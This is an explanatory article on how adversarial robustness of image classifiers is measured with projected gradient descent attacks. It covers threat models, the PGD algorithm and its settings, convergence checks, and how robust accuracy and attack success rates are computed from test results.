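# Measuring adversarial robustness with PGD attacks on test samples

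## What does attacking a test set measure?

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine learning model keeps giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. To estimate it, researchers usually run a program, called an attack, that searches for a small change to each test sample that will cause an error, then count the samples the model still gets right. Most of this work concerns image classifiers, and the most common attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes an image in many small steps that raise the model's error while keeping the total change within a fixed limit. The test yields the robust accuracy, which is the share of all test samples that the model classifies correctly both before and under attack, and the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked samples on which the attack works.

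### Classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label. The usual test case is CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes such as frog, ship and truck. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. The files store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale them to between 0 and 1. A neural network uses the rescaled numbers to compute a score, called a logit, for each class. It returns the class with the highest logit as the label.

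Training uses a loss because it needs a finer measure of error than right or wrong. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. The model's ten probabilities are computed by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose a picture of a frog gets a logit of 5 for frog, 3 for deer and 0 for everything else. The frog probability is then about 0.84 and the loss about 0.17. If the picture is altered so that the logits for frog and deer become 3.5 and 4, the frog probability falls to 0.35, the loss rises to 1.06, and the answer changes to deer. PGD alters the picture to increase the loss, with the aim of changing the answer.

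Engineers fit the network's weights on a training set and hold back a separate test set, which has 10,000 pictures for CIFAR-10. The share of test pictures that the network labels correctly is its clean accuracy. A network with high clean accuracy can still mislabel near copies of those pictures. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that for every sample they tried, on all the networks they studied, they could make the network mislabel it with a barely visible change. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples.

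Later work fixed a limit on the change in advance. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) starts from a picture that the classifier labels correctly. It defines an altered version as an adversarial example if it lies within a distance ε of the original, is still a valid picture (all values between 0 and 1), and has its highest logit on a wrong class. The number ε is the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, the most widely reported setting lets the attacker change all 3,072 values by up to 8/255 each, which is eight steps on the original 0-to-255 scale. A person can still easily recognize what the altered picture shows.

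Such a small change can do damage because it acts on every input value at once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) worked this out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* for a single linear unit, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε × m × n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. For a CIFAR-10 picture and a budget of 8/255, that is about 96 times the average weight size. Moving one input across its entire range, from 0 to 1, changes the sum by only that input's weight. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that they behave linearly enough to be vulnerable for the same reason.

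A defence is any training method or added component meant to make a model harder to attack. The best known is adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to label them correctly.

### The threat model

A claim that a classifier is robust needs a threat model, which states what the classifier should be robust against. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a methods guide by researchers who have worked on both attacks and defences, says a threat model should cover the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Without one, it argues, a claim of robustness is either impossible to test or trivially false. For example, an attacker with no limits could paste a truck over a frog in an image, and we would learn nothing about the classifier from the result.

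In most CIFAR-10 tests, an attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label. A targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong label. In other fields, only one direction of error matters. For example, a malware author wants the detector to classify a malicious program as harmless, and gains nothing if it flags a harmless program as malicious.

The attacker's capability depends mostly on the budget and the norm used to measure it. The L-infinity norm of a change is its largest single entry in absolute value, so a budget of 8/255 caps each value separately but doesn't limit how many values change. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 1.74. Changing one value from 0 to 1 gives an L2 norm of only 1, but an L-infinity norm about 32 times the budget. A network can therefore be robust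 under one norm but not the other, and a robustness figure means little without its norm and ε. For the same reason, Carlini and colleagues ask attackers to respect the stated limit. If a defence is claimed to be robust to L2 changes of up to 1.5, an adversarial example that is only within a limit set in another norm may be a useful discovery, but it does not refute the claim.

Few researchers think these norms describe real attackers well. Carlini and colleagues call the threat model "highly limited", but defend it because it is precise and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues instead that 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because even simple detection algorithms can identify images altered that much almost perfectly. This is a reasonable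 objection for deployed systems, which may well include a detector. It is weaker for the classifier, which still gives the wrong label, and the detector is itself a defence that an informed attacker would try to fool.

Measured robustness depends heavily on how much the attacker knows. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel value. With black-box access, the attacker can at most query the model and see its outputs. Evaluators normally assume white-box access and full knowledge of the defence. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Secrets about a method tend to get out, and a defence that works only while nobody has studied it offers little protection. Also, a model with no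 adversarial examples within the budget is safe from attackers who know less, but resisting those attackers does not show that it would resist an informed one. Carlini and colleagues do allow a defender some secrets, if they are easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract them by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input qualify, but a single fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can find it by comparing the actual output with the expected one and then subtract it.

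### True robust accuracy, and why an attack only bounds it

Once the threat model is fixed, the quantity that evaluators would like to know has an exact definition. True robust accuracy is the share of test samples for which no allowed change, including no change at all, causes an error. For n test pictures x₁ … xₙ with correct labels y₁ … yₙ, a classifier f and an L-infinity budget ε:

true robust accuracy = (1/n) × the number of i for which f(x′) = yᵢ for every valid picture x′ with ‖x′ − xᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε

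A picture has too many allowed versions to check every one. Even if the attacker keeps to whole steps on the 0-to-255 scale, each of the picture's 3,072 values has up to 17 settings within the budget (eight down, eight up, and unchanged), which gives up to about 10^3780 versions.

Sampling the allowed versions of an image at random does not help much in finding the harmful ones. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, yet a network still labelled 51% correctly. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large as the noise brought accuracy on the same kind of image to zero. The harmful versions fill a tiny part of the allowed region, so an attack has to search for them.

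There is also no known shortcut to an exact answer. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a program for proving properties of neural networks, proved that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units (units that pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero). No known method for NP-complete problems stays fast as the problem grows. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) concluded that finding the most damaging change is NP-hard for such networks. Even approximating the smallest adversarial change can be hard when its size is measured by the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute sizes of all the changes. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), Weng, Zhang and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee an answer within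 a factor of roughly ln n of the smallest change, where n is the number of neurons. These results concern the hardest networks, and a particular network may be easier, but exact checks have been slow in practice too. Weng and colleagues note that checking one data point exactly could take hours on a network with 5 inputs and 300 hidden neurons, and a CIFAR-10 classifier has 3,072 inputs. Faster proofs that cover only some of the samples do exist, and they yield certified accuracy, a lower bound on true robust accuracy.

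An attack gives an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, the share of test samples it classifies correctly under every allowed change. When the attack finds an allowed change that produces a wrong label, that sample is not robust, and anyone can confirm this by running the altered picture through the model. When the attack finds nothing, the sample may be robust or the search may have missed a change that works, and the result looks the same in both cases. The measured robust accuracy therefore counts all the truly robust samples plus an unknown number that a better search would have broken. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reported a CIFAR-10 network with 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. The network's true robust accuracy on those test pictures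 is therefore at most 45.8%, and the attack alone can't establish a lower bound above zero.

Ordinary test accuracy may come out too high or too low by chance, and a larger test set shrinks that error. The error of an attack always makes the model look more robust than it is, and more test pictures do not reduce it. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines adversarial risk as the average, over samples, of the highest loss that any allowed change can cause. An attack measures a surrogate, the average loss on the changes it found, which can never exceed the adversarial risk. The paper calls the gap between the two the model's obscurity to that attack. PixelDefend, a defence that tries to clean up a picture before classifying it, kept 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in its original evaluation but less than 10% when Uesato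 and colleagues used a stronger attack, so at least 65 of the 75 percentage points came from the weakness of the original search.

### Reasons for measuring the worst case

Carlini and colleagues give three reasons for wanting to know how a model performs in the worst case. An upper bound of unknown tightness is more useful for some of these purposes than for others.

Security is the most obvious reason to attack a test set. People have an incentive to look for weaknesses in a classifier that would let them slip malware past a detector or an advertisement past an ad-blocker. The guide expresses more doubt about the most popular example in the literature, altered road signs that confuse a self-driving car, since few attackers would profit from it. The one-sided error is a problem for security decisions because it always makes the system look safer than it is. Security is also the purpose that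 the norm budget fits worst, because a malware author needs the program to keep working and does not care how many bytes differ.

Worst-case testing can also find rare failures that involve no attacker. If a system fails once in a billion random situations, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. A deliberate search may find it quickly, and if a strong search finds nothing, that is good evidence that random variation within the same limits will not cause failures either.

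The remaining reason is scientific. Networks match or beat people on clean pictures in many image tasks, but changes that don't affect a person's answer can reduce a network's accuracy to chance. Carlini and colleagues treat this gap as a measure of progress towards human-level perception that ordinary accuracy does not capture, though they add that some adversarial examples also seem to fool people who see a picture only briefly. An upper bound on robust accuracy is often enough for this purpose, because a low bound already shows that the network and the person use the picture differently.

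### From one gradient step to many

The search has improved over time. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest L2 change that would produce a chosen wrong label, using a general-purpose optimiser that was too slow for routine use. The following year, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a much faster test, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. FGSM was also fast enough to use in training, and the gains looked impressive. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, one network's error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9% after training on such examples.

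Those gains depended heavily on the test. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained a network for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, on one-step adversarial examples and then attacked it with a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. Against one-step examples it kept 74.5% accuracy, close to its clean accuracy of about 77%. Against an attack that took many small steps it kept 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for a network without any defence. Another warning sign was that networks trained on FGSM examples sometimes scored higher on attacked pictures than on clean ones. This happened because FGSM uses the correct label to compute the change, which leaves a pattern in the picture that the network can use to identify the label.

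*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explained how one-step training goes wrong. A network can lower its training loss by becoming robust or by curving its loss surface so sharply around each picture that a single gradient points in a useless direction. The networks examined in the paper had curved their loss surfaces, and the one-step attack had become weak against them even though many adversarial examples remained.

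Mądry and colleagues responded by making the search stronger in both training and testing. Their PGD attack starts from a random point within the budget and takes many gradient steps. It differs in little more than the random start from the iterative attack that Kurakin and colleagues had already used. Mądry and colleagues showed that training against PGD gave robustness that held up against a range of other attacks, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. The CIFAR-10 network with 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD scored 56.1% under FGSM, so testing with FGSM alone would have overstated its robustness by at least ten points.

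By 2019 Carlini and colleagues were advising evaluators never to rely on FGSM alone and to start with PGD for L-infinity budgets. A year later, Croce and Hein described PGD as the most popular way to test robustness, but they had also found that it could fail badly. They combined two improved versions of PGD with two attacks of other kinds into a standard test called AutoAttack. The public leaderboard *RobustBench* (2020) ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. One CIFAR-10 entry from October 2020 has a clean accuracy of 91.10% and a robust accuracy of 65.87%. Like the earlier 45.8%, the robust accuracy is an upper bound.

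## How does a PGD attack search for a misclassified input?

PGD treats the attack as an optimisation problem, in which the goal is to find an allowed version of a picture with the highest possible loss. Finding the exact maximum is usually infeasible, so PGD moves towards a high loss but may not reach the highest.

### The algorithm

The attacker needs a picture x with its correct label y, a classifier f, a loss L, a budget ε, a step size α and a number of steps N. One run of the attack goes as follows:

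1. Choose a starting point x⁽⁰⁾, either the original picture or the original plus random noise within the budget. For an L-infinity budget, the noise on each pixel value is usually a uniform random number between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient g = ∇ₓL(f(x⁽ᵗ⁾), y). It has one entry per pixel value. Training uses gradients to change the network's weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the picture changes.
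3. Take a step. For an L-infinity budget, add α to every value with a positive gradient entry and subtract α from every value with a negative one. For an L2 budget, add α × g / ‖g‖₂, which moves the picture a straight-line distance of α.
4. Project the result back onto the budget. Under L-infinity, any value more than ε from its original goes back to exactly ε away. Under L2, if the total change δ is longer than ε, multiply it by ε / ‖δ‖₂.
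5. Clip every value to between 0 and 1, so that the result is a valid picture.
6. Run the new picture through the classifier. Stop if the label is wrong. Otherwise return to line 2, until N steps are done.

For an L-infinity budget, lines 2 to 5 fit into one formula, in which Π stands for projection and clipping together:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π[ x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(x⁽ᵗ⁾), y)) ]

Clipping cannot push the picture back outside the budget, because the original values already lie between 0 and 1 and any value that clipping changes moves closer to its original.

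The stopping rule differs between implementations. Some run all N steps and test only the final image. This can miss a misclassified image found earlier, because a later step may return it to the correct label. In their experiments, Croce and Hein avoided this problem by tracking the best result found so far.

The name "projected gradient descent" is a little misleading, since the attack increases the loss. Mądry and colleagues describe it as descent on the negative of the loss. Cevher (2024), in the university lecture slides *Mathematics of Data*, calls the name incorrect and uses "proximal gradient ascent" for the method that steps along the gradient itself. Cevher adds that practitioners prefer repeated steps along the sign of the gradient.

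Mądry and colleagues chose steps that use only the sign of the gradient because they make the step size α simpler to set. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks towards zero as the probability of the correct class approaches 1, so if steps depended on the gradient's size, an α that suits one picture would barely change another. With the sign, a step changes each pixel value by α unless its gradient entry is zero. The sign is also the best choice when the loss is linear, a result that Meyer (2017), in *Notes on Maximization of Inner Products over Norm Balls*, explains through the relationship between norms and inner products. An L-infinity budget limits the change to each pixel value separately, so the attacker should change every value by the full amount allowed. Under an L2 budget, the limit applies to all the changes combined, and the attacker should make larger changes where the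 gradient is steeper.

The older FGSM attack is the special case with one step, no random start and α = ε:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

PGD recomputes the gradient after every short step, so an N-step attack takes about N times as much computation as a one-step attack like FGSM. The extra steps help little when the perturbation budget is small. Mądry and colleagues observed that the loss is then often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same adversarial examples as PGD.

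### An example with two pixels

Suppose a picture has only two pixel values, a and b, and the classifier chooses between two classes. Its margin, the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the other, is 2a − b − 0.4. The label is correct while the margin is positive. At a = 0.5 and b = 0.4 the margin is 0.2. With two classes, raising the cross-entropy loss is the same as lowering the margin, so each sign step lowers a and raises b. With ε = 0.1, a step size of 0.04 and a start at the original picture, the attack runs like this:

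| Step | a | b | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.48 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.10 |

The label is wrong after the second step, so an attack that stops at its first success ends there. If the attack continued, a third step would take a to 0.38 and b to 0.52, each 0.12 from its original value. Projection would then return them to 0.40 and 0.50, and further steps would change nothing.

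With ε = 0.05, the attack gets no further than a = 0.45 and b = 0.45, where the margin is 0.05 and the label is still correct. Because the model is linear, this failure proves that no change within the budget can succeed. At every point, lowering a reduces the margin by twice the change in a, and raising b reduces it by the change in b. The lowest margin within the budget is therefore 0.2 − 3ε, so an attack can succeed only if ε exceeds about 0.067. FGSM finds the same lowest point in a single step. Under an L2 budget, the lowest margin is 0.2 − √5 × ε by the same reasoning, so the attacker needs an ε of at least 0.089.

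The proof no longer holds once the model contains a single ReLU unit. Suppose the margin is 2a − b − 0.4 − 10 × max(0, a − 0.52). At the original picture a is 0.5, so the last term is zero and the gradient is the same as before. With ε = 0.05, the attack again lowers a, raises b and stops at a margin of 0.05, however many steps it takes. But the picture with a = 0.55 and b = 0.45 is also within the budget, and its margin is −0.05. The attack can find it only by starting with a above 0.52, because raising a lowers the margin only above that value. A uniform random start between 0.45 and 0.55 is above 0.52 30% of the time.

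Deep networks contain thousands of such units, so their gradients can change direction many times within the budget. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) measured this in small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, using the cosine similarity between the gradients at successive steps. The similarity is 1 when the gradients point the same way, as they always do in a linear model, and 0 when they are at right angles. At the start of the attack, it averaged 0.758 for a network adversarially trained with a budget of 0.1 but only 0.198 for one trained with a budget of 0.2, so a single gradient would have been a poor guide to the second network.

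### What each setting does

The number of steps N and the step size α determine how far the attack can travel. Under an L-infinity budget, a value that starts at one end of its allowed range has to move 2ε to reach the other, so N × α should be at least 2ε. Some published attacks don't meet this condition. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01, which can move a value by at most 0.4 when the full range is 0.6. Their CIFAR-10 training attack took 7 steps of size 2 with a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, so it could move a value by at most 14 when the full range is 16. The steps in their 20-step test attack added up to 40, more than enough to cross the range. The network's accuracy was 50.0% under 7 steps and 45.8% under 20. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) based the step size on the budget, using 40 steps of 2ε/40, which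 is just enough to cross the range.

Beyond this minimum, extra steps do not help much if the step size is wrong. Croce and Hein ran 1,000 steps against adversarially trained networks, with fixed step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε. The loss levelled off after a few steps for all but the smallest step sizes, which did not end up with better results, so the number of steps is a misleading measure of an attack's strength. *WITCHcraft* (2020), which draws the step size at random, had a growing advantage over fixed-step PGD on MNIST as the number of steps rose from 100 to 500, although all the accuracies were within about 1.5 percentage points of each other.

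A sign step as large as 2ε moves every value with a nonzero gradient to one end of its range, so the attack jumps between corners of the allowed region instead of searching inside it. Croce and Hein compared step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum (a term that carries part of the previous move into the next). A step of ε/4 with momentum most often gave the lowest robust accuracy, but the best choice varied between networks. Steps of 2ε did much worse on most networks, but did best on a few where the gradients were a poor guide and the attack worked more like an informed random search. Some attacks adjust the step size as they run, so the user doesn't have to choose one.

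A restart repeats the run from a new random point, and the sample counts as broken if any run succeeds. If one run has probability q of finding an adversarial example, r independent runs find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − q)ʳ. In the ReLU example q is 0.3, so three runs find one 66% of the time and ten runs 97%. For a sample with q = 0.01, ten runs find one only about 10% of the time. Carlini and colleagues note that earlier work found at least ten random starts effective. Restarts without a random start are useless on an ordinary network because every run follows the same path.

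A PGD attack changes the input to increase a loss. The gradient of cross-entropy pushes the correct logit down and all the wrong ones up, in proportion to their current probabilities. A common alternative is the CW loss, the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, which is positive exactly when the network misclassifies the input. The two losses gave similar results on the networks in Mądry and colleagues' paper. On MNIST, with 40 steps and one start, accuracy under attack was 93.2% with cross-entropy and 94.0% with CW. The choice of loss matters far more for networks whose cross-entropy gradients vanish.

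The attacker can also choose between an untargeted and a targeted search. An untargeted search raises the loss for the correct label y. A targeted search picks a wrong label t and lowers the loss for t, so the step in the update formula changes sign:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π[ x⁽ᵗ⁾ − α · sign(∇ₓL(f(x⁽ᵗ⁾), t)) ]

An attacker who accepts any wrong label may still do better by targeting each wrong label in turn. Carlini and colleagues point out that reducing confidence in the correct label and increasing confidence in a particular wrong one are different searches, which can end at different inputs, even though any targeted success is also an untargeted one. Croce and Hein compared nine targeted runs with five untargeted restarts, using an improved PGD with a different loss. Targeting gave a lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 cases on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and ImageNet. For one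 CIFAR-10 defence, robust accuracy was 48.41% with the untargeted search and 35.93% with the targeted one. On MNIST, the untargeted search usually did better.

### What "PGD-20" leaves open

Papers often label their test "PGD-20", which specifies only the number of steps. Readers also need the norm and budget, the step size, the starting point, the number of restarts, the loss, the attack's goal, and whether a success before the last step counts. Durgule's PGD-20 used steps of 0.25ε, a random start and three restarts, and counted the worst case for each sample. Mądry and colleagues used the same step size in their 20-step test on CIFAR-10, but their results list no restarts for it. Two attacks with the same label can therefore differ threefold in the number of gradients they compute per image.

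Different implementations of PGD can give different results with the same nominal settings. *Targeted vs. Untargeted PGD attacks*, a tutorial for the SecML-Torch software library, compares three implementations on five CIFAR-10 images. In the untargeted test, two implementations caused misclassifications on all five images and the third on four. In the targeted test, which used a larger budget, two succeeded on all five and the third on only one. Five images are far too few to measure robustness, but the tutorial switches off the random start, so random starting points cannot explain the gap. The tutorial's text also gives 10 steps for the untargeted attack, while its code runs 5.

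Carlini and colleagues ask authors to report every setting and how they chose it. A usable description might say that the attack was untargeted, used cross-entropy loss and an L-infinity budget of 8/255, and took 100 steps of size 2/255 from each of ten uniform random starts. It would also say that the attack succeeded on a sample if any step from any start produced a wrong label.

### The case for PGD as a universal first-order attack

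PGD became the standard test largely because of an argument that Mądry and colleagues made in 2017. They described robust training as a problem with two levels:

min over θ of E[ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the network's weights, δ for the change to the picture, and E for the average over samples. The attack searches for the inner maximum, and training searches for the outer minimum. If PGD comes close to the inner maximum, a network with a low loss under PGD should also resist other attacks with the same budget. Finding the inner maximum looked hopeless because a deep network's loss has many local maxima, points from which every small move lowers the loss, and PGD can stop at any of them.

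To see how much it matters where PGD stops, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of five pictures from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10. For each picture and network, the final losses fell in a narrow range without outliers. The end points were about as far apart as two random points in the allowed region would be, so PGD was finding many different maxima with similar losses. They therefore conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only gradients, would do much better than PGD. Since nearly all practical optimisation in machine learning uses first-order methods, they considered robustness to PGD a broad guarantee. They compared it to cryptography, where a system only has to resist attackers with realistic computing power.

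The evidence is suggestive, but the paper itself concedes that isolated maxima with a much higher loss could exist. Ten pictures are also a small sample. And similar losses do not imply the same label: when a picture ends up close to the decision boundary, a slight difference in loss can determine whether the attack succeeds. The paper's own MNIST results show this effect. These are the accuracies of its adversarially trained network with ε = 0.3:

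| | 1 start | 20 starts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 steps | 91.8% | 89.3% |

The network's error rate was 6.8% under the weakest of these attacks and 10.7% under the strongest, even though its final losses were supposed to be nearly independent of the starting point. The weakest attack took 40 gradient computations per picture, while the strongest took as many as 2,000.

Later tests qualified the argument further. Croce and Hein attacked released versions of the two networks, whose clean accuracies differ slightly from those in the 2017 paper. AutoAttack lowered accuracy to 44.04% on the CIFAR-10 network and 88.50% on the MNIST network. On MNIST, Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, lowered accuracy to 88.56% on its own, while an improved PGD with cross-entropy lowered it only to 90.57%. The conjecture covers only attacks that use gradients, so this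 result does not contradict it, but it shows that an attacker with less information about the network can sometimes do better. The conjecture was still a good approximation for these two networks, and PGD came within a few points of the best known attack. PGD did much worse on defences that disrupt the gradients, which the 2017 experiments did not examine.

### Testing whether the search has converged

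An attack has converged when more computation no longer breaks more samples. To check this, Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps until the success rate stops rising. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, they expect white-box attacks to converge within 100 or 1,000 steps of size 1, but they also cite a case that needed a million. They see little reason to stop early, since hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

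The test should also vary the number of restarts, because accuracy can level off as steps increase but still fall with more restarts. In the ReLU example, an attack from the original picture gives the same result after 10, 20 or 1,000 steps, and only a random start finds the adversarial example. The evaluator can record how many new samples each restart breaks, and continue until several restarts in a row add almost none. In Mądry and colleagues' MNIST table, accuracy was still falling with both more steps and more restarts. With 20 starts, going from 40 to 100 steps broke another 1.1% of the test set, so the 89.3% accuracy had not converged. Changing the step size is also worth trying, since a search that bounces between the same few points will not benefit from more steps.

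Running PGD with 100 steps and ten restarts on the full CIFAR-10 test set requires up to 10 million gradient computations. The evaluator can avoid much of this computation by dropping each sample as soon as one run finds a misclassified input for it, since that already shows the sample is not robust. Carlini and colleagues also allow evaluators to check the number of steps on only a few inputs.

Checking the loss curve takes less computation but is less reliable. Durgule judged 20 steps to be enough because the loss had levelled off before the last one. But that curve was an average over 3,000 samples, and an average can look flat while a few samples are still about to cross the boundary. Durgule also recorded the step at which each sample first fails, which is more informative. If failures keep appearing in the final steps, a longer run will probably find more. Carlini and colleagues suggest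 also plotting the loss for individual inputs, and trying a smaller step size if the loss doesn't improve on most steps. They also advise checking that the iterative attack beats a single-step attack, since a worse result often means the iterative attack contains a mistake.

A search can pass all these checks and still miss adversarial examples. If only one in 10,000 starting points leads to an adversarial example for a particular sample, ten restarts will miss it 99.9% of the time, and the curve will look flat.

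## Which samples are attacked, and how are the results turned into a rate?

An attack on a sample either finds a misclassified version of it or fails. Evaluators combine thousands of these outcomes into a percentage, which depends on which samples they attacked and what number they divided the successes by.

The evaluator chooses the test samples, records the network's answer on each unaltered sample, then runs the attack and records the answers again. These records are worth keeping sample by sample, because no one can recover the individual results from two published percentages.

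### Choosing the samples

Studies on CIFAR-10 commonly attack all 10,000 test pictures, as Croce and Hein did, and as Dong, Fu and colleagues did in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019). ImageNet pictures are larger and the networks slower, so both groups used only 1,000 of its validation pictures, which Dong and colleagues chose at random. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019), Brendel, Rauber and colleagues used 1,000 samples for every network because they ran each attack five times with up to 96 combinations of settings. A random subset estimates the same quantity as the full set, but with more sampling error.

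Next, the evaluator runs the unaltered samples through the network and marks the ones it labels correctly, called clean-correct samples. The rest need not be attacked, since a sample the network already gets wrong cannot be robust. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) attack the clean-correct samples and count the rest as errors.

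Suppose a network labels 800 of 1,000 test pictures correctly, and PGD then makes it mislabel 320 of those 800. The network is now wrong on 520 pictures, but the attack caused only 320 of these errors. Counting all 520 as successes would give a success rate of 52%, and even an attack that did nothing would have a rate of 20%. For this reason, *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of attacks on models that combine sound, video and text, computes its success rate only on samples the model gets right before the attack.

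The filter can also cause the opposite error, making robust accuracy look too high. After discarding the 200 misclassified pictures, an evaluator might find that the network withstood the attack on 480 of the remaining 800 and report a robust accuracy of 60%. The correct figure is 48%, because robust accuracy is a share of all 1,000 test samples.

Each network has its own set of clean-correct samples, so two networks tested on the same 1,000 pictures may have success rates based on different pictures. Some evaluators keep only the pictures that several models classify correctly, which changes what the rate measures. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark for models that make decisions about text and images, uses a separate clean-correct set for each model and also excludes samples for which the attack produced no valid response.

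### The formulas

Let x₁ … xₙ be all the test samples, y₁ … yₙ their correct labels, f the classifier, and xᵢ′ the version of xᵢ that the attack returns. The main rates are:

clean accuracy = (1/n) × the number of i for which f(xᵢ) = yᵢ

robust accuracy = (1/n) × the number of i for which f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and f(xᵢ′) = yᵢ

untargeted ASR = (the number of i for which f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and f(xᵢ′) ≠ yᵢ) / (the number of i for which f(xᵢ) = yᵢ)

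In the example, clean accuracy is 80%, robust accuracy is 48%, and the attack success rate (ASR) is 320/800, or 40%.

Papers differ more in what they call these rates than in how they calculate them. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on systems that recognise objects in radar images, lists "fooling rate", "attack success rate" and "error rate" as names for the untargeted ASR above. Its main figure is the average of the per-class rates, which can differ from the pooled rate when the classes have different numbers of clean-correct samples. If an attack breaks 45 of 90 samples in one class and all 10 in another, the average of the two rates is 75%, although the attack broke only 55% of the samples.

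A few papers define ASR differently. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* divides the number of successfully altered samples by the number of all samples, and describes the result as robust accuracy from the attacker's point of view. That description is exact only if samples misclassified before the attack count as successes, which gives 52% in the example. If they don't count, the rate is 32%, and calculating the robust accuracy also requires the clean accuracy. The same evaluation can therefore give an attack success rate of 32%, 40% or 52%, depending on the definition.

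For targeted attacks, Dong and colleagues pick each sample's target label tᵢ at random from the wrong classes and divide the successes by all n samples:

targeted ASR = (1/n) × the number of i for which f(xᵢ′) = tᵢ

This formula has no clean-correct filter, so some of the network's ordinary errors can count as successes. In the example, if the 200 misclassified pictures are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the network already assigns the target label to about 22 of them. If the attack doesn't change those predictions, they add 2.2 percentage points to the rate. *DecisionRobust* avoids this by dividing its targeted successes by the number of clean-correct samples.

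Targeted ASR does not determine robust accuracy under either formula. An attack that tries to make the network classify a frog as a truck may make it predict "deer" instead. The targeted attack has then failed, but the network has still misclassified the image. Croce and Hein use targeted searches inside AutoAttack but count any wrong label as a success, so their results are ordinary robust accuracies.

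### Calculating ASR from the two accuracies

Many papers report clean and robust accuracy but not ASR. A reader can usually calculate it. Let C be the number of clean-correct samples and B the number of those that the attack breaks. Clean accuracy is then C/n and robust accuracy is (C − B)/n, so their ratio is (C − B)/C, or 1 − B/C. Since B/C is the ASR:

ASR = 1 − robust accuracy / clean accuracy

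In the example, this is 1 − 0.48/0.80, or 40%. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues write the same identity as robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − ASR).

The identity holds exactly if both accuracies come from the same samples and the robust accuracy counts only samples that the network also classified correctly before the attack. The first condition fails when a paper measures clean accuracy on the full test set and robust accuracy on a subset. Croce and Hein note that some of the robust accuracies they compared with their own were measured on subsets.

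The second condition fails when the evaluator attacks every sample and then counts the correct answers, which is how Dong and colleagues define accuracy under attack. The model may then label an altered picture correctly after mislabeling the original. If this happens for R pictures, the measured accuracy is (C − B + R)/n, and the ASR calculated from the identity is too low by R/C. If the model correctly classifies 20 of the example's 200 misclassified pictures after the attack, the accuracy is 50%, and the calculated ASR is 37.5% instead of 40%.

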